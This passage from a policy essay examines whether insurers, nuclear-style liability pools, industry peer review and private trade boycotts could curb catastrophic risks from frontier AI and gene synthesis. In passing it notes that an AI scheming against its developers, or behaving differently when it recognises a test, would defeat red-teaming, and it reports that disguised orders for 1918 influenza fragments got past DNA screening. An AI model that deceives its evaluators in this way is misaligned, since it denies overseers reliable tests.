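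Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* likewise credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication common. But neither it nor Trout gives figures for the insurance claims that scans or required controls have prevented. A convincing test would compare similar companies whose insurers introduced a requirement at different times. Boomhower made a similar comparison using the timing of licence renewals. CSIS is less optimistic. It says the cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature and never built a way to verify customers' security.

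Trout also cites financial evidence. An insurer's loss ratio is the share of its premiums that it pays out in claims, and the usual target is between 40% and 60%. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers' loss ratio for the year was only 32.4%. Trout attributes the large losses that followed in 2020 and 2021 mainly to criminals exploiting the pandemic and the sudden shift to remote work. That may explain much of the surge, but Schwarcz and Wolff say the jump in ransomware claims began in 2019, before the pandemic.

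An insurer can also have a good loss ratio while doing nothing to improve security. Suppose it covers 100 retailers of the same size. The 50 careful ones each claim $10,000 a year, and the 50 careless ones each claim $50,000. If the insurer charges every retailer $60,000 a year, it collects $6 million and pays out $3 million, a loss ratio of 50%. If a careless retailer becomes careful, the insurer saves $40,000 a year but the retailer's premium stays the same. Trout accepts that profits are weak evidence of how well insurers price individual customers, and that insurers also stay profitable by excluding catastrophes or capping what they pay for them.

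Cyber insurers have reason to be cautious, because companies everywhere use Windows and Amazon's cloud service, and one flaw could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. A flood insurer, by contrast, can spread its customers over many river valleys. One estimate from 2023 puts the insured loss from a once-in-250-years cyber event at $30 billion in the United States alone. Many insurers exclude attacks by foreign states or on critical infrastructure, and they have at times asked the government to pay losses beyond what they cover.

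### Will AI insurance repeat the pattern?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do no better with AI. Most known incidents come from voluntary reports, and companies have strong reasons to hide failures. Sometimes the victim can't tell that AI was involved, as when a criminal uses it to find a flaw in the victim's software. Insurers would need rare expertise to examine an AI system, and there is little agreement about which safeguards they should require. Many companies build on the same few models, so a fault in one model could affect a large share of an insurer's customers. Because AI can cause losses covered by many kinds of policy, from general liability to cyber, perhaps no single team of underwriters will see enough of them to become expert.

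The argument applies mainly to general-purpose AI systems and to disasters such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Self-driving cars are an exception because their crashes are hard to hide and frequent enough to study, so insurers may learn to price the risk. Some narrow uses of AI are also exceptions, and a few insurers have for years sold guarantees that an AI system will perform a specific task to a certain standard.

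Trout agrees that rapid change is a serious problem, but thinks the shortage of past losses matters less. An insurer can hire people to attack a live AI system quite cheaply (red-teaming), but can't melt down a reactor to study the result. AI accidents may also involve fewer intelligent opponents than hacking does, unless the AI is scheming against its developers. Red-teaming would be much better than a questionnaire, but it can only find failures that the testers look for and that the system shows under test, so it would fail on a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

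Trout also draws a different lesson from the disclosure laws than Schwarcz and Wolff do. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the laws led to lawsuits, which created an industry devoted to limiting liability. Trout argues that the laws made breaches harder to conceal, so companies and their insurers turned more of their attention to preventing harm. Both accounts can be true at different stages, and all three scholars want AI companies to disclose more.

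They disagree about what to do next. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require reports, audits and tests early, without waiting for insurers. They acknowledge that regulators will have the same trouble as insurers in deciding which safeguards work. But a regulator can compel every company to report, including those that would leave an insurer that asked them to. Congress did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks until 2022, ten years after the government had looked to insurers to gather the data.

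### From frequent accidents to unseen ones

In these studies, insurance did the most good where insurers could observe something closely tied to the harm and base premiums on it, such as a steel tank, a driver's braking or a driller's safety record. Most cyber insurers based premiums on revenue instead. In Texas, compulsory cover also worked by making a dangerous business too expensive for firms that could never have paid for its accidents. This second effect requires insurers to know less about how accidents happen, so it may carry over more easily to a new technology.

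The measured successes all concern harms that happen often. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that 6,300 new tank leaks occurred each year. The average driver in Jin and Vasserman's data made a liability claim only about once in ten years, but a million drivers still have many accidents each year. As with boilers, insurers could learn from these losses, and economists could measure whether they fell. For an event that has never happened, an insurer has to base its price on a theory of how the event would come about.

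Trout finds that insurers can handle catastrophic risks tolerably well if they know the risk exists. Life insurers had modelled pandemics before Covid-19 and came through it fairly well, while insurers that covered business interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. This is evidence about insurers' solvency, though, and life insurers did not reduce the virus's deadliness. The millennium bug is more relevant to whether insurers reduce harm. In the 1990s, repeated warnings that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 led insurers to exclude the losses and press customers to fix their systems. Nobody knows how many systems would have failed otherwise.

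Moral hazard may be milder for rare events. Trout cites laboratory experiments by Mol and colleagues in which insurance reduced people's care less when a loss was very unlikely. One possible reason is that people pay little attention to such risks even when uninsured. If so, insurance can't reduce their care by much, but insurers would have to induce nearly all the precautions people take.

Insurance also has to remain available if it is to reduce harm. *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance* describes the American market for pollution cover after Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980. By 1983 at least a dozen insurers were selling policies, and more than 40 had joined a pool to share the risk. By the end of 1984 the London reinsurers had pulled out and many insurers had followed. About eight insurers were left worldwide, mostly covering small sites such as petrol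 stations and dry cleaners. Only two still insured places like chemical plants, where a catastrophe was most likely.

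## Why is nuclear power the closest precedent?

Nuclear reactors and frontier AI pose the same two problems for insurers. The company responsible could not pay for the worst accident, and insurers have few past claims to guide their prices. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes civilian nuclear power as the most direct parallel to frontier AI, though it acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. Insurers have covered American reactors since the 1950s, whereas they stopped covering most chemical plants within a few years of the Superfund law. But they took on reactors with help from Congress, and most of the money now available for claims comes from the reactors' owners.

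### Why the first reactors needed a special law

In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build reactors, but utilities feared ruinous lawsuits and insurers were wary. Hanson (2021), who chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, approved a draft report to Congress on this history in *SECY-21-0072*. Insurers supplied much of the draft's chapter on insurance. According to the draft, insurers were wary because there would be few reactors to spread the risk over, there was no record of losses, and the worst case would be unprecedented. They had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million of cover. In 1956 they formed a pool that could offer $60 million, which was still far too little for a meltdown near a city.

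The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the total liability for an accident. It required operators of large reactors to buy as much private insurance as they could get on reasonable terms, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The system also channels liability to the operator, so if a supplier's faulty valve causes an accident, the operator's policy pays on the supplier's behalf. Without this rule, the supplier, the builder and the operator would each need nuclear insurance, and an insurer that had sold policies to all three could pay three times for one accident.

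The policies also provide a form of strict liability for the worst accidents. Insurers and operators waive most of their usual defences, so a victim only has to show that nuclear material from the plant caused the harm. The government's role shrank after 1975, when Congress began to replace the $500 million federal indemnity for large reactors with a levy on their owners.

### What an operator owes for an accident elsewhere

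Each reactor site must now carry $500 million of private cover, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. If that isn't enough, they owe a surcharge of up to 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor. Together, these layers come to a little over $16 billion. Congress has committed to consider further relief if damages exceed that total, but hasn't promised any particular sum.

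Suppose an accident does $5 billion of harm outside the plant. The site's own policy pays the first $500 million. The other $4.5 billion, split across 95 reactors, is about $47 million each. A company with one reactor owes $47 million even if the accident is a thousand miles away, and a company with ten owes $470 million. If an accident exhausts the fund, each reactor's bill is about $166 million. Owners can pay in instalments. The 2018 rules capped instalments at $20.5 million a year and the total at $131 million, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Updates Price-Anderson Secondary Layer Protection* (2018), so paying in full would have taken about seven years.

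Every operator therefore loses money if any other has a serious accident. But the owner of a single reactor bears only about 1% of the shared layer, so it has little reason to pay for inspecting another company's plant. Lloyd's underwriters who each insured £100 of a ship had the same problem, and they solved it with a shared register.

The levy also falls equally on every large reactor, including the one that had the accident (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A careless operator therefore owes no more per reactor than a careful one. Operators have other reasons to avoid an accident, such as the risk of losing the reactor and perhaps their licence, but the levy itself does almost nothing to punish carelessness.

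### How the insurers inspect and set prices

American Nuclear Insurers, the present pool, had 23 member companies in 2019. Each takes a fixed share of the pool's risks and isn't responsible if another member fails to pay. The pool has no competitor in this business, so no rival can copy its research and no customer can leave for an insurer that asks fewer questions.

In an interview for WTW's *The Atomic Effect* (2026), Seth Breitmaier, one of the pool's engineers, said its inspectors examine fire protection, radioactive waste, groundwater monitoring, shipping, emergency plans, and how the plant measures and limits its workers' exposure to radiation. He said the inspections are meant to make claims less likely and to ensure the pool can defend itself against those that arise. Only the first goal necessarily makes anyone safer, though good radiation records may serve both. American Nuclear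 Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes the pool's inspections as a supplement to those of the NRC and the industry's own institute.

The pool's underwriters set premiums largely by judgement. They consider the reactor's type, size and containment building, and the people and property nearby. They then compare its operating record with those of the other insured reactors and lower or raise the premium. The premium can also change with the site's engineering rating, which can fall if the operator hasn't dealt with a hazard such as flooding.

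These adjustments are probably too small to have much influence. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour earns $1.2 million a day, so even doubling its premium would cost less than one extra day out of service. The pool's ability to refuse cover is more powerful, because an operator can't meet the Act's requirements without insurance or some other proof that it can pay.

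The pool also holds about three-quarters of each premium in reserve for ten years and then refunds part of it, depending on the whole industry's claims. By 2018 it had returned 62% of the reserves collected between 1957 and 2008. The refunds give operators another shared interest in safety, but a plant can't earn a larger refund just by improving its own record.

The pool has been unusually stable. It raised its limit after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and again after the attacks of September 2001, when other insurers were cutting back, although several members left after the attacks and the pool relies on the government's terrorism insurance programme. But the limit has not kept up with inflation. The original $60 million was worth $546 million in 2019 dollars, while the limit in 2019, after six decades of experience, was $450 million.

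### Hostages of each other

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The pool had money available for evacuated families almost immediately, and it eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million available. The accident also exposed a gap in the Act, which covered harm to the public but not the cost of cleaning up the plant. The NRC later required property insurance for cleanup, now at least $1.06 billion per site. In 1980 the utilities founded a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which is now the only company that provides this insurance.

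In December 1979 the industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects plants and trains their staff. The political scientist Joseph Rees wrote about INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title comes from a speech by Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told other utility executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Another accident anywhere might turn the public against all of them. For example, several European countries decided to give up nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

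INPO works mainly through peer review. Its teams visit a plant, assess the staff, equipment, procedures and management, and report to the company's chief executive in front of the plant's managers. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk in the Financial Services* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) reports that INPO had done more than 1,200 of these reviews by 2010. Each plant gets a grade from one (best) to five (worst). At an annual meeting, INPO's president showed the chief executives everyone's grades by name, which one of them described to Rees as "management by embarrassment".

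The public never sees these grades. At first INPO sent its reports to every utility, but Rees found that inspectors softened the reports because executives were nervous about who else might read them. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and INPO's chief executive said that discussions became more candid. But the secrecy also means that people living near a plant can't find out if other nuclear operators consider it dangerous.

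The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania tested INPO's power. Its reviewers found that managers there would not enforce standards, and they found serious problems again a year later. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the chief executive of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, and met him in private, with little effect. An industry panel then criticised the company's senior managers so harshly that the board pushed them into early retirement. Their successors carried out the reforms. But the NRC was also putting pressure on the company. It had already ordered the plant to shut in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty, and INPO had, unusually, shared its warnings with the agency.

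INPO membership is formally voluntary, but insurance makes it very hard to run a reactor without it. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*). A utility that left INPO would therefore lose its NEIL membership and the property insurance that the NRC requires. NEIL also takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums, so a poor review costs the utility money.

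### Did the plants become safer?

A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors were running about 60% of the time, and by the late 2000s more than 90%, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). These figures mainly measure reliability rather than safety, because a reactor may run for months without stopping whether its owner maintains it well or ignores warning signs.

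Unplanned shutdowns are a better indicator, since many begin with a fault. Taylor and Wolak cite a 1996 study in which David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell found that the risk of an unplanned shutdown was already falling before 1979 and fell faster afterwards. Plants with the worst records improved the most. Peer pressure would produce this pattern, but so would closer attention from the NRC, and unusually bad records also tend to improve by chance. INPO's own index of plant performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004.

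The United States has had no comparable accident since 1979, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each reactor had a 1 in 4,500 chance of a serious accident every year, a hundred reactors running for 45 years would still have a 37% chance of avoiding one.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement to credit to INPO. Every plant joined, so there is no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its own oversight at the same time. Some commentators say the NRC leaves much of its work to INPO and often adopts INPO's standards, which makes their effects even harder to separate. Companies with several plants also bought single ones, and the number of operators fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by about 2012. France reached high operating efficiency earlier than the United States by using standard designs and giving one owner many plants. Regulators in some U.S. states also began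 to pay utilities more for keeping their reactors running, and later many plants could sell their power at market prices.

Taylor and Wolak still consider INPO a major cause of the improvement, and the Peach Bottom case supports them to some extent. John Gudgel also concludes that insurance can improve safety, in *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), a dissertation that Trout relies on heavily. There is good evidence that private bodies found real problems and sometimes forced companies to fix them, but it doesn't show how they would have performed without a public regulator that could close a plant.

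### Is the liability cap a subsidy?

Critics argue that the cap lets nuclear companies impose a risk without paying for it. *Nuclear Power* (2026), from the free-market research institute AIER, argues that the market should determine both insurance and safety, without government incentives. On this view, if nobody will insure a reactor for the full harm it could do, that is a reason not to build it.

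The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of the worst accident, which nobody can measure well. Suppose that accident would do $100 billion of harm, $84 billion more than the fund could pay. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 per reactor each year, the expected uncovered harm is $840,000 per reactor each year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it is $8.4 million, or about $1 for each megawatt-hour that a large reactor produces. Researchers also disagree about what to count, and Horst's *The Economics of Nuclear Power* aims to correct earlier work on both the definition and the size of the subsidy.

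Defenders reply that unlimited liability would be worth little to victims, because a bankrupt utility can't pay. Under the Act, victims can claim on a fund that, in 2020, was larger than the private money available in the next ten countries combined. Trout adds that a cap well above a company's assets, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, is better than liability that in practice stops at those assets.

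The Price-Anderson Act provides for compensation better than it deters accidents. The $16 billion cap applies to the industry as a whole, while the operator at fault owes only about $166 million per reactor beyond its insurance. A utility worth several billion dollars could lose much more under ordinary liability. The Act may therefore have weakened the utility's incentive to be careful, so that safety depends more on the NRC, INPO and the utility's fear of losing the plant.

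The Department of Energy (2023) also defended the system, telling Congress that its promise to cover its contractors' liability supports safety and has no adequate alternative, though it was defending its own programme. The NRC was more cautious about a long extension of the Act. In 2021 it recommended ten years instead of the usual twenty, mainly because companies were starting to deploy new kinds of reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Congress later extended the Act to 2065.

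Another objection is that self-regulation arrived late. The pool had insured reactors for two decades before Three Mile Island, yet the industry founded INPO only after that accident. INPO's international counterpart followed the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Defenders can answer that the industry at least learned from an accident that did the public fairly little harm, and the utilities did act within months. An industry whose first serious accident is a catastrophe would not have the chance to learn from a milder one.

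INPO also has critics who think it does too much. Devanney, a blogger, calls it a monopoly run by big utilities that don't welcome new competitors, and says it pursues safety without weighing the cost or the harm done by other sources of electricity. If he is right, a private body, like a public agency, can restrict an industry too tightly because it takes the blame for accidents and gets little credit for cheap power.

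### What happened when the loss was too large

Japanese law made TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, liable without limit, but Japan requires only about $1.1 billion of financial cover. A tsunami caused meltdowns at the plant in March 2011, and in 2016 the government put the total cost at 21.5 trillion yen, then close to $190 billion. The government set up a fund to lend TEPCO the money for compensation and took control of the company in 2012.

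Unlimited liability did not prevent the accident or ensure that TEPCO could pay for it. The American system would have had more money ready, but its fund would have covered less than a seventh of the roughly $120 billion in the Japanese estimate for compensation, decontamination and storing contaminated soil. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) concludes that only governments can reliably ensure full compensation once claims exceed what private parties can pay.

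The American pool had no insured loss from Fukushima, and only one member left afterwards. But the pool's limit is $500 million per site, so this is weak evidence of how insurers would respond to a bill for the whole disaster.

### What Trout takes from the nuclear case

In his 2024 paper, Trout proposes a similar system for frontier AI. Developers would be strictly liable for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Including near misses would let claims and investigations begin before a disaster. As with reactors, the law would cap the developer's liability, direct all claims to the developer and make insurance compulsory. Trout suggests that raising the cap much beyond about $200 billion would reduce AI development without making developers more careful.

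Apart from the judgment-proof problem, Trout supports compulsory insurance because the companies that get furthest ahead may be those that most underestimate the danger. A premium would make them pay now for a risk they would otherwise dismiss. He expects insurers to model how accidents could happen, inspect developers and lobby for stricter rules, as nuclear insurers do. Insurers would probably have to form a pool to offer enough cover. Alternatively, developers could own a mutual, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also suggests. Trout intends all this to supplement regulation, not replace it.

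The nuclear record shows that insurers can stay in a market with almost no loss data if the law limits their exposure and requires customers to buy insurance. But private insurers supply only about 3% of the $15 billion American fund for nuclear accidents, and the rest depends on having 95 reactors to share the bill. If five AI developers had to raise the same amount, each would owe $3 billion. For a $200 billion fund, each would owe $40 billion.

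Self-regulation may also be harder to copy. In 1979, regulators set most utilities' electricity prices, so a utility had little to gain from taking risks and could help another run its plant well without losing much. AI developers compete directly, and sharing a safety method may reveal how a model works. Taylor and Wolak also point out that utilities feared for their whole industry because the country could get its electricity from other sources. Banks had less reason to watch one another, since governments considered finance essential. Trout expects an AI accident on the scale of Three Mile Island to damage every developer's reputation. But if governments come to see AI as indispensable, developers may behave more like banks than utilities.

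## Can contracts, arbitration and refusal to trade restrain people who never agreed?

Private inspection of American reactors works partly because the government won't let anyone run a reactor without insurance. Advocates of a stateless system want people to enforce that requirement instead, by refusing to trade with uninsured operators.

In Soares's sketch, most people and firms would sign a broad agreement to trade fairly and not steal, and nobody respectable would do business with those who hadn't signed. Soares would add a clause making signatories liable for the harm they cause. Anyone who imposed a risk they couldn't cover, from their own funds or through insurance, would count as a kind of thief, because they would keep the winnings of a gamble and leave others with the losses. The penalty would be exclusion from trade rather than violence, and anyone who imposed a risk of extinction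 would have to pay for it in advance.

Soares admits that a risk is harder to detect than a theft. One commenter on his post added that somebody has to judge how large a risk is before any harm occurs, and could abuse that discretion to suppress useful activities. Soares doesn't think the world has the machinery for such an agreement, so in practice he wants an alliance of states, like those that have dealt with nuclear weapons, to enforce a halt to AI development.

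Mises Daily's *Law without the State*, an excerpt from a book by the economist Robert Murphy, describes a stateless legal system in more detail. An employer would hire only people who had promised in writing not to steal and to accept the rulings of a named arbitration agency. An agency that took bribes would lose customers as word spread. Insurers would guarantee each person's promises, as a co-signer guarantees a loan, and would pay victims if the culprit could not. If the damages for murder were $10 million and a customer had a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone in the next year, the break-even premium would be $10. A person no insurer would cover would struggle to find a job or rent a home.

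Murphy does allow some force. Property owners would admit only visitors who had agreed that armed men could remove them if a reputable arbitrator found them guilty of a crime. Since everyone is always on somebody's property, most people would have consented in advance to being arrested almost anywhere they went.

Insurers would also ask what weapons a customer kept at home, and Murphy expects they would probably refuse to cover anyone with nuclear, chemical or biological ones. By his own arithmetic, at $10 million a death, a laboratory with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people would owe a premium of $80 billion a year, and no insurer could pay the claim. The laboratory would therefore go uninsured, and its owner would be shut out of trade. But an owner who already had the equipment, lived on his own land and needed little from other people could carry on.

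### When the threat of exclusion is enough

Suppose a trader earns *v* a year from honest trade and values a dollar next year at *δ* dollars today. All future trade is then worth *δv/(1 − δ)* today. If everyone would permanently refuse to deal with a known cheat, the trader is better off staying honest as long as the one-time gain from cheating is smaller than that sum.

A merchant who earns $100,000 a year and values next year's dollar at 90 cents has future trade worth $900,000, so he won't cheat for $500,000 but will for $2 million. If cheats have only a 50% chance of being caught, he expects to lose $450,000, and cheating for $500,000 becomes worthwhile. If he plans to retire in three years, he has only about $244,000 to lose, even if he is certain to be caught.

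The threat can work even among people who seldom meet twice. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models a community where traders keep changing partners. Each earns 1 from an honest deal. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns *α*, which is more than 1, and the victim loses *β*. The cheater must then deal honestly with his next partner while that partner cheats him, after which the community forgives him. He therefore gains *α* − 1 now and loses 1 + *β* in the next deal, so cheating is unprofitable if his discount factor, *δ*, is at least (*α* − 1)/(1 + *β*). He must also prefer taking his punishment to cheating again, which requires *δ* to be at least *β*/(1 + *β*). If *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, both conditions hold when *δ* is at least one half.

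Traders punish cheats because other traders will punish anyone who doesn't. The system's weakness is that traders can't punish a cheat they can't identify.

Catastrophic technology breaks these conditions in two ways. First, the prize may be too large. An AI developer with profits of $20 billion a year, discounting the future as the merchant does, would lose $180 billion if everyone refused to deal with it forever. If it believed it had a one-in-four chance of earning $1 trillion by being first to build a much more powerful system, the gamble would be worth $250 billion. The new system might also make the developer less dependent on the firms boycotting it.

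The harm may also be irreversible. When a merchant delivers bad cloth, the buyer loses some money and everyone learns to avoid the merchant. If a laboratory releases a virus that kills most of humanity, the survivors can refuse to trade with the laboratory's owner, but that doesn't undo the harm. The threat of losing trade doesn't deter someone who wants to kill everyone, because he doesn't value future trade.

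Refusal to trade can still help if it comes early enough to deprive a project of something it needs. A chip maker could refuse to supply a reckless AI developer, just as oil terminals turn away tankers without liability cover. This would stop even a developer that didn't care about its future trade. But someone has to find the project in time, and every capable supplier has to refuse, even though the developer can offer a very high price to any that will sell.

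### Diamonds, Maghribi traders and medieval fairs

New York's diamond dealers are the standard modern example of merchants who enforce their own contracts. Diamonds are valuable, easy to carry and almost impossible to trace, so a dealer who takes stones on credit could sell them abroad before a court could act (Richman 2009, *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms*). Yet dealers routinely seal deals with a handshake and the words "mazel u'broche".

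*Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) describes how New York diamond dealers settled disputes through their own club. The Diamond Dealers Club had about 2,000 members, who handled about 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States. Members had to bring their disputes to the club's arbitrators instead of a court. They filed around 150 complaints a year, of which 30 to 40 went to judgment. The club kept a judgment secret if the loser paid promptly. If he hadn't paid within ten working days, it posted his picture in the clubrooms and notified the other diamond exchanges in a worldwide federation of twenty. A dealer who didn't pay in New York could therefore lose business in the other cities where he traded.

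The club preferred suspending members to expelling them, because an expelled dealer has nothing left to lose and may sue the club or challenge the award in court. A merchant about to retire also has little to lose. Richman, in *Community Enforcement of Informal Contracts*, finds that family ties largely solved this problem, because a dealer who stayed honest until his last deal could pass on his good name to his children. Many brokers and cutters were also ultra-Orthodox Jews, who valued their place in the religious community as much as their wealth. These conditions are hard to meet and may not last. Richman (2017) reports in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* that by then dealers trusted one another less and had lost confidence in the industry's arbitration.

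The dealers could also rely on the state, because New York courts would confirm an arbitrator's award and enforce it like a judgment of their own. Winners rarely needed this help, partly because a court case would have made the loser's default public, and partly because the club's rules added 15% to the award to cover the winner's legal costs. So Bernstein's evidence shows that merchants can resolve most disputes without going to court, but it doesn't show how they would behave if there were no courts.

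Medieval trade might offer a purer test of private enforcement, because states were weaker then, but the evidence on the Maghribi traders is disputed. They were Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century and relied on agents in distant ports. The economist Avner Greif, who studied them, summarises his view in *Debate Regarding the Maghribi Traders* that an agent who cheated one merchant risked losing the business of the whole group. Edwards and Ogilvie reply in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* that none of his examples shows the group acting together in this way, and that the traders used the courts.

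Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates who helped to enforce contracts informally, and Greif accepts that courts and reputation generally both matter. They disagree about which mattered more to the Maghribis. Greif found thousands of agency relationships in the surviving documents but fewer than six court documents that might concern disputes between merchants and agents. This is good evidence that merchants seldom sued their agents, but it doesn't show that the courts were unimportant, because an agent who expects to lose in court may pay up before anyone sues. It also doesn't show that the whole group would have boycotted a cheat, since the merchant he cheated might simply have stopped using him.

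The trade fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France, are a weaker example of private enforcement. Milgrom and colleagues used them to illustrate a system in which private judges kept records of traders' conduct. A merchant who didn't ask the judge about a new partner before dealing with him couldn't bring a dispute to the judge later, so merchants had a reason to stay informed. The judges didn't need police, because merchants who ignored a ruling would lose their future trade at the fairs.

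The model is a good account of how a private court could work, but it doesn't seem to describe these fairs. *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) found that public courts enforced the contracts. The counts of Champagne, who earned a great deal from the fairs, ran four tiers of courts. They also appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and jail people. Towns and the church ran courts too, and foreign merchants sometimes chose those instead. According to Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, some researchers doubt that the "law merchant", the commercial law supposedly shared by Europe's merchants, ever existed as a legal code.

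The counts used refusal to trade against people their courts couldn't reach. When men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–43, the count threatened to ban every Piacenzan merchant unless the city compensated the victims. The threat worked well against these outsiders because one ruler controlled entry to a market that Piacenza's merchants needed.

In all these cases the victims were mostly members of the trading community. A cheated diamond dealer knew who had cheated him, could bring a complaint and was worth keeping as a customer. The club sometimes heard complaints from non-members, but only if the member agreed. The people most at risk from a new virus or AI system may not know the project exists, and they usually do no business with its developers that they could withdraw.

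### Screening orders for DNA

Some firms refuse trade to protect strangers. A customer can send a genetic sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. This is useful for medical research but might also help someone recreate a dangerous virus. In 2009 several of these companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Members agree to compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences and to check that customers are legitimate. They have said they account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

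That share overstates the protection, because a customer refused by one company can try another. If a fifth of equally large suppliers don't screen, a buyer who tries one at random has a 20% chance of avoiding screening. A buyer who tries ten has an 89% chance, unless the companies that refuse him warn somebody. Screening is therefore much better at stopping a careless buyer than a determined one. It also costs money and delays orders, which gives suppliers outside the agreement an advantage in price and speed.

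Members can also miss dangerous orders. In a test published in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt used simple disguises to order pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. Together, the pieces would have been enough to rebuild the virus. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on the premises. No outside company then sees the order, so the machine itself has to do any screening.

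The US government has tried to strengthen the agreement through purchases it funds. It published voluntary screening guidance in 2010, and in 2024 the White House set out a framework under which federally funded scientists would buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. Such a rule gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen, because those that don't would lose some of their best customers. But it has little effect on suppliers that sell mainly to other buyers, particularly those abroad.

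### Agreements among AI developers

AI developers have also made promises to protect outsiders. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. But each company sets its own levels, and none agreed to let an arbitrator decide whether it had exceeded them, or to stop trading with companies that exceeded theirs.

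AI developers might go further and agree on a common limit to how capable their systems may become. Refusing to trade with violators would enforce this limit only if everyone could recognise a breach. Diamond arbitrators can easily tell whether a dealer has paid, but a system's capability is much harder to measure. If developers couldn't agree on what counts as a breach, a company that passed the limit could claim it hadn't, and its suppliers would have an excuse to keep selling to it. Suppliers and customers would have to do much of the punishing, because developers are mainly rivals and have less trade with one another to withdraw.

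An agreed limit might also be illegal. American courts have traditionally treated an agreement among competitors to refuse to deal with someone as unlawful, whatever its purpose. Richman argues for an exception when the boycott upholds contracts that courts can't enforce, as among the diamond dealers. He wants judges to weigh that benefit against the risk that established firms will use a boycott to keep out efficient newcomers. AI would carry the same risk, because the largest developers might set a safety standard that only they could afford to meet.

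But Richman's exception fits AI poorly. The diamond dealers' boycott makes trade in diamonds easier, whereas a limit on AI would hold back the product to protect other people. The closest case he mentions is a boycott by fishermen in Monterey, California, which a federal court held illegal in 1941, although the legal scholar Jonathan Adler argues that such boycotts limited catches and conserved fish stocks. In 1978 the US Supreme Court also rejected a safety defence from an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court ruled that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

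Developers have safer options. Each can adopt a limit on its own, and they can probably share safety research without much legal risk. They could also ask Congress for an exemption that would let them agree on limits. But the private agreement would then depend on the state's permission, and probably on an official checking that the companies weren't using it to raise prices.

### Huemer's argument for an intrusive state

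Even if every major developer signed and kept such an agreement, others might not. In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), the philosopher Michael Huemer calls this kind of problem the first argument against libertarianism that he has found hard to answer. He observes that technology tends to let people achieve larger effects at lower cost, and that people can use almost any powerful technology destructively. If these trends continue, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply, and people are so varied that somebody among 8 billion will want to.

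Huemer considers three responses. Governments could control only the most dangerous technologies, but they may not recognise all of them in time. People could build defences, but attacking is usually cheaper. He recalls the American defence secretary Robert McNamara telling the Soviet Union that if it built a missile shield, the United States would build more missiles. The remaining option is constant surveillance of everyone, including officials. Huemer doesn't welcome this, and he ends by asking readers for a better idea.

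Several readers objected that governments are themselves the greatest danger. Huemer answered that almost any large group of people would decide against destroying the world, so the technology is far safer with a few governments than with every individual. In an invented example where each of 8 billion people has a one-in-a-billion chance of using a world-destroying weapon in a given year, the chance that nobody uses it that year is about 1 in 3,000. If only 200 governments had the weapon, and each was 100,000 times as likely as an individual to use it, the yearly risk would be about 2%. That is much lower, but humanity would still have only a 13% chance of getting through a century.

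As a more private solution, another reader proposed making manufacturers and distributors heavily liable for what their customers do. He argued that gun sellers would then check buyers far more thoroughly than any government does. The same rule would give DNA suppliers a strong reason to screen. But courts would have to impose the liability, and a supplier without enough assets to pay the damages would still take too little care over a sale that could kill millions.

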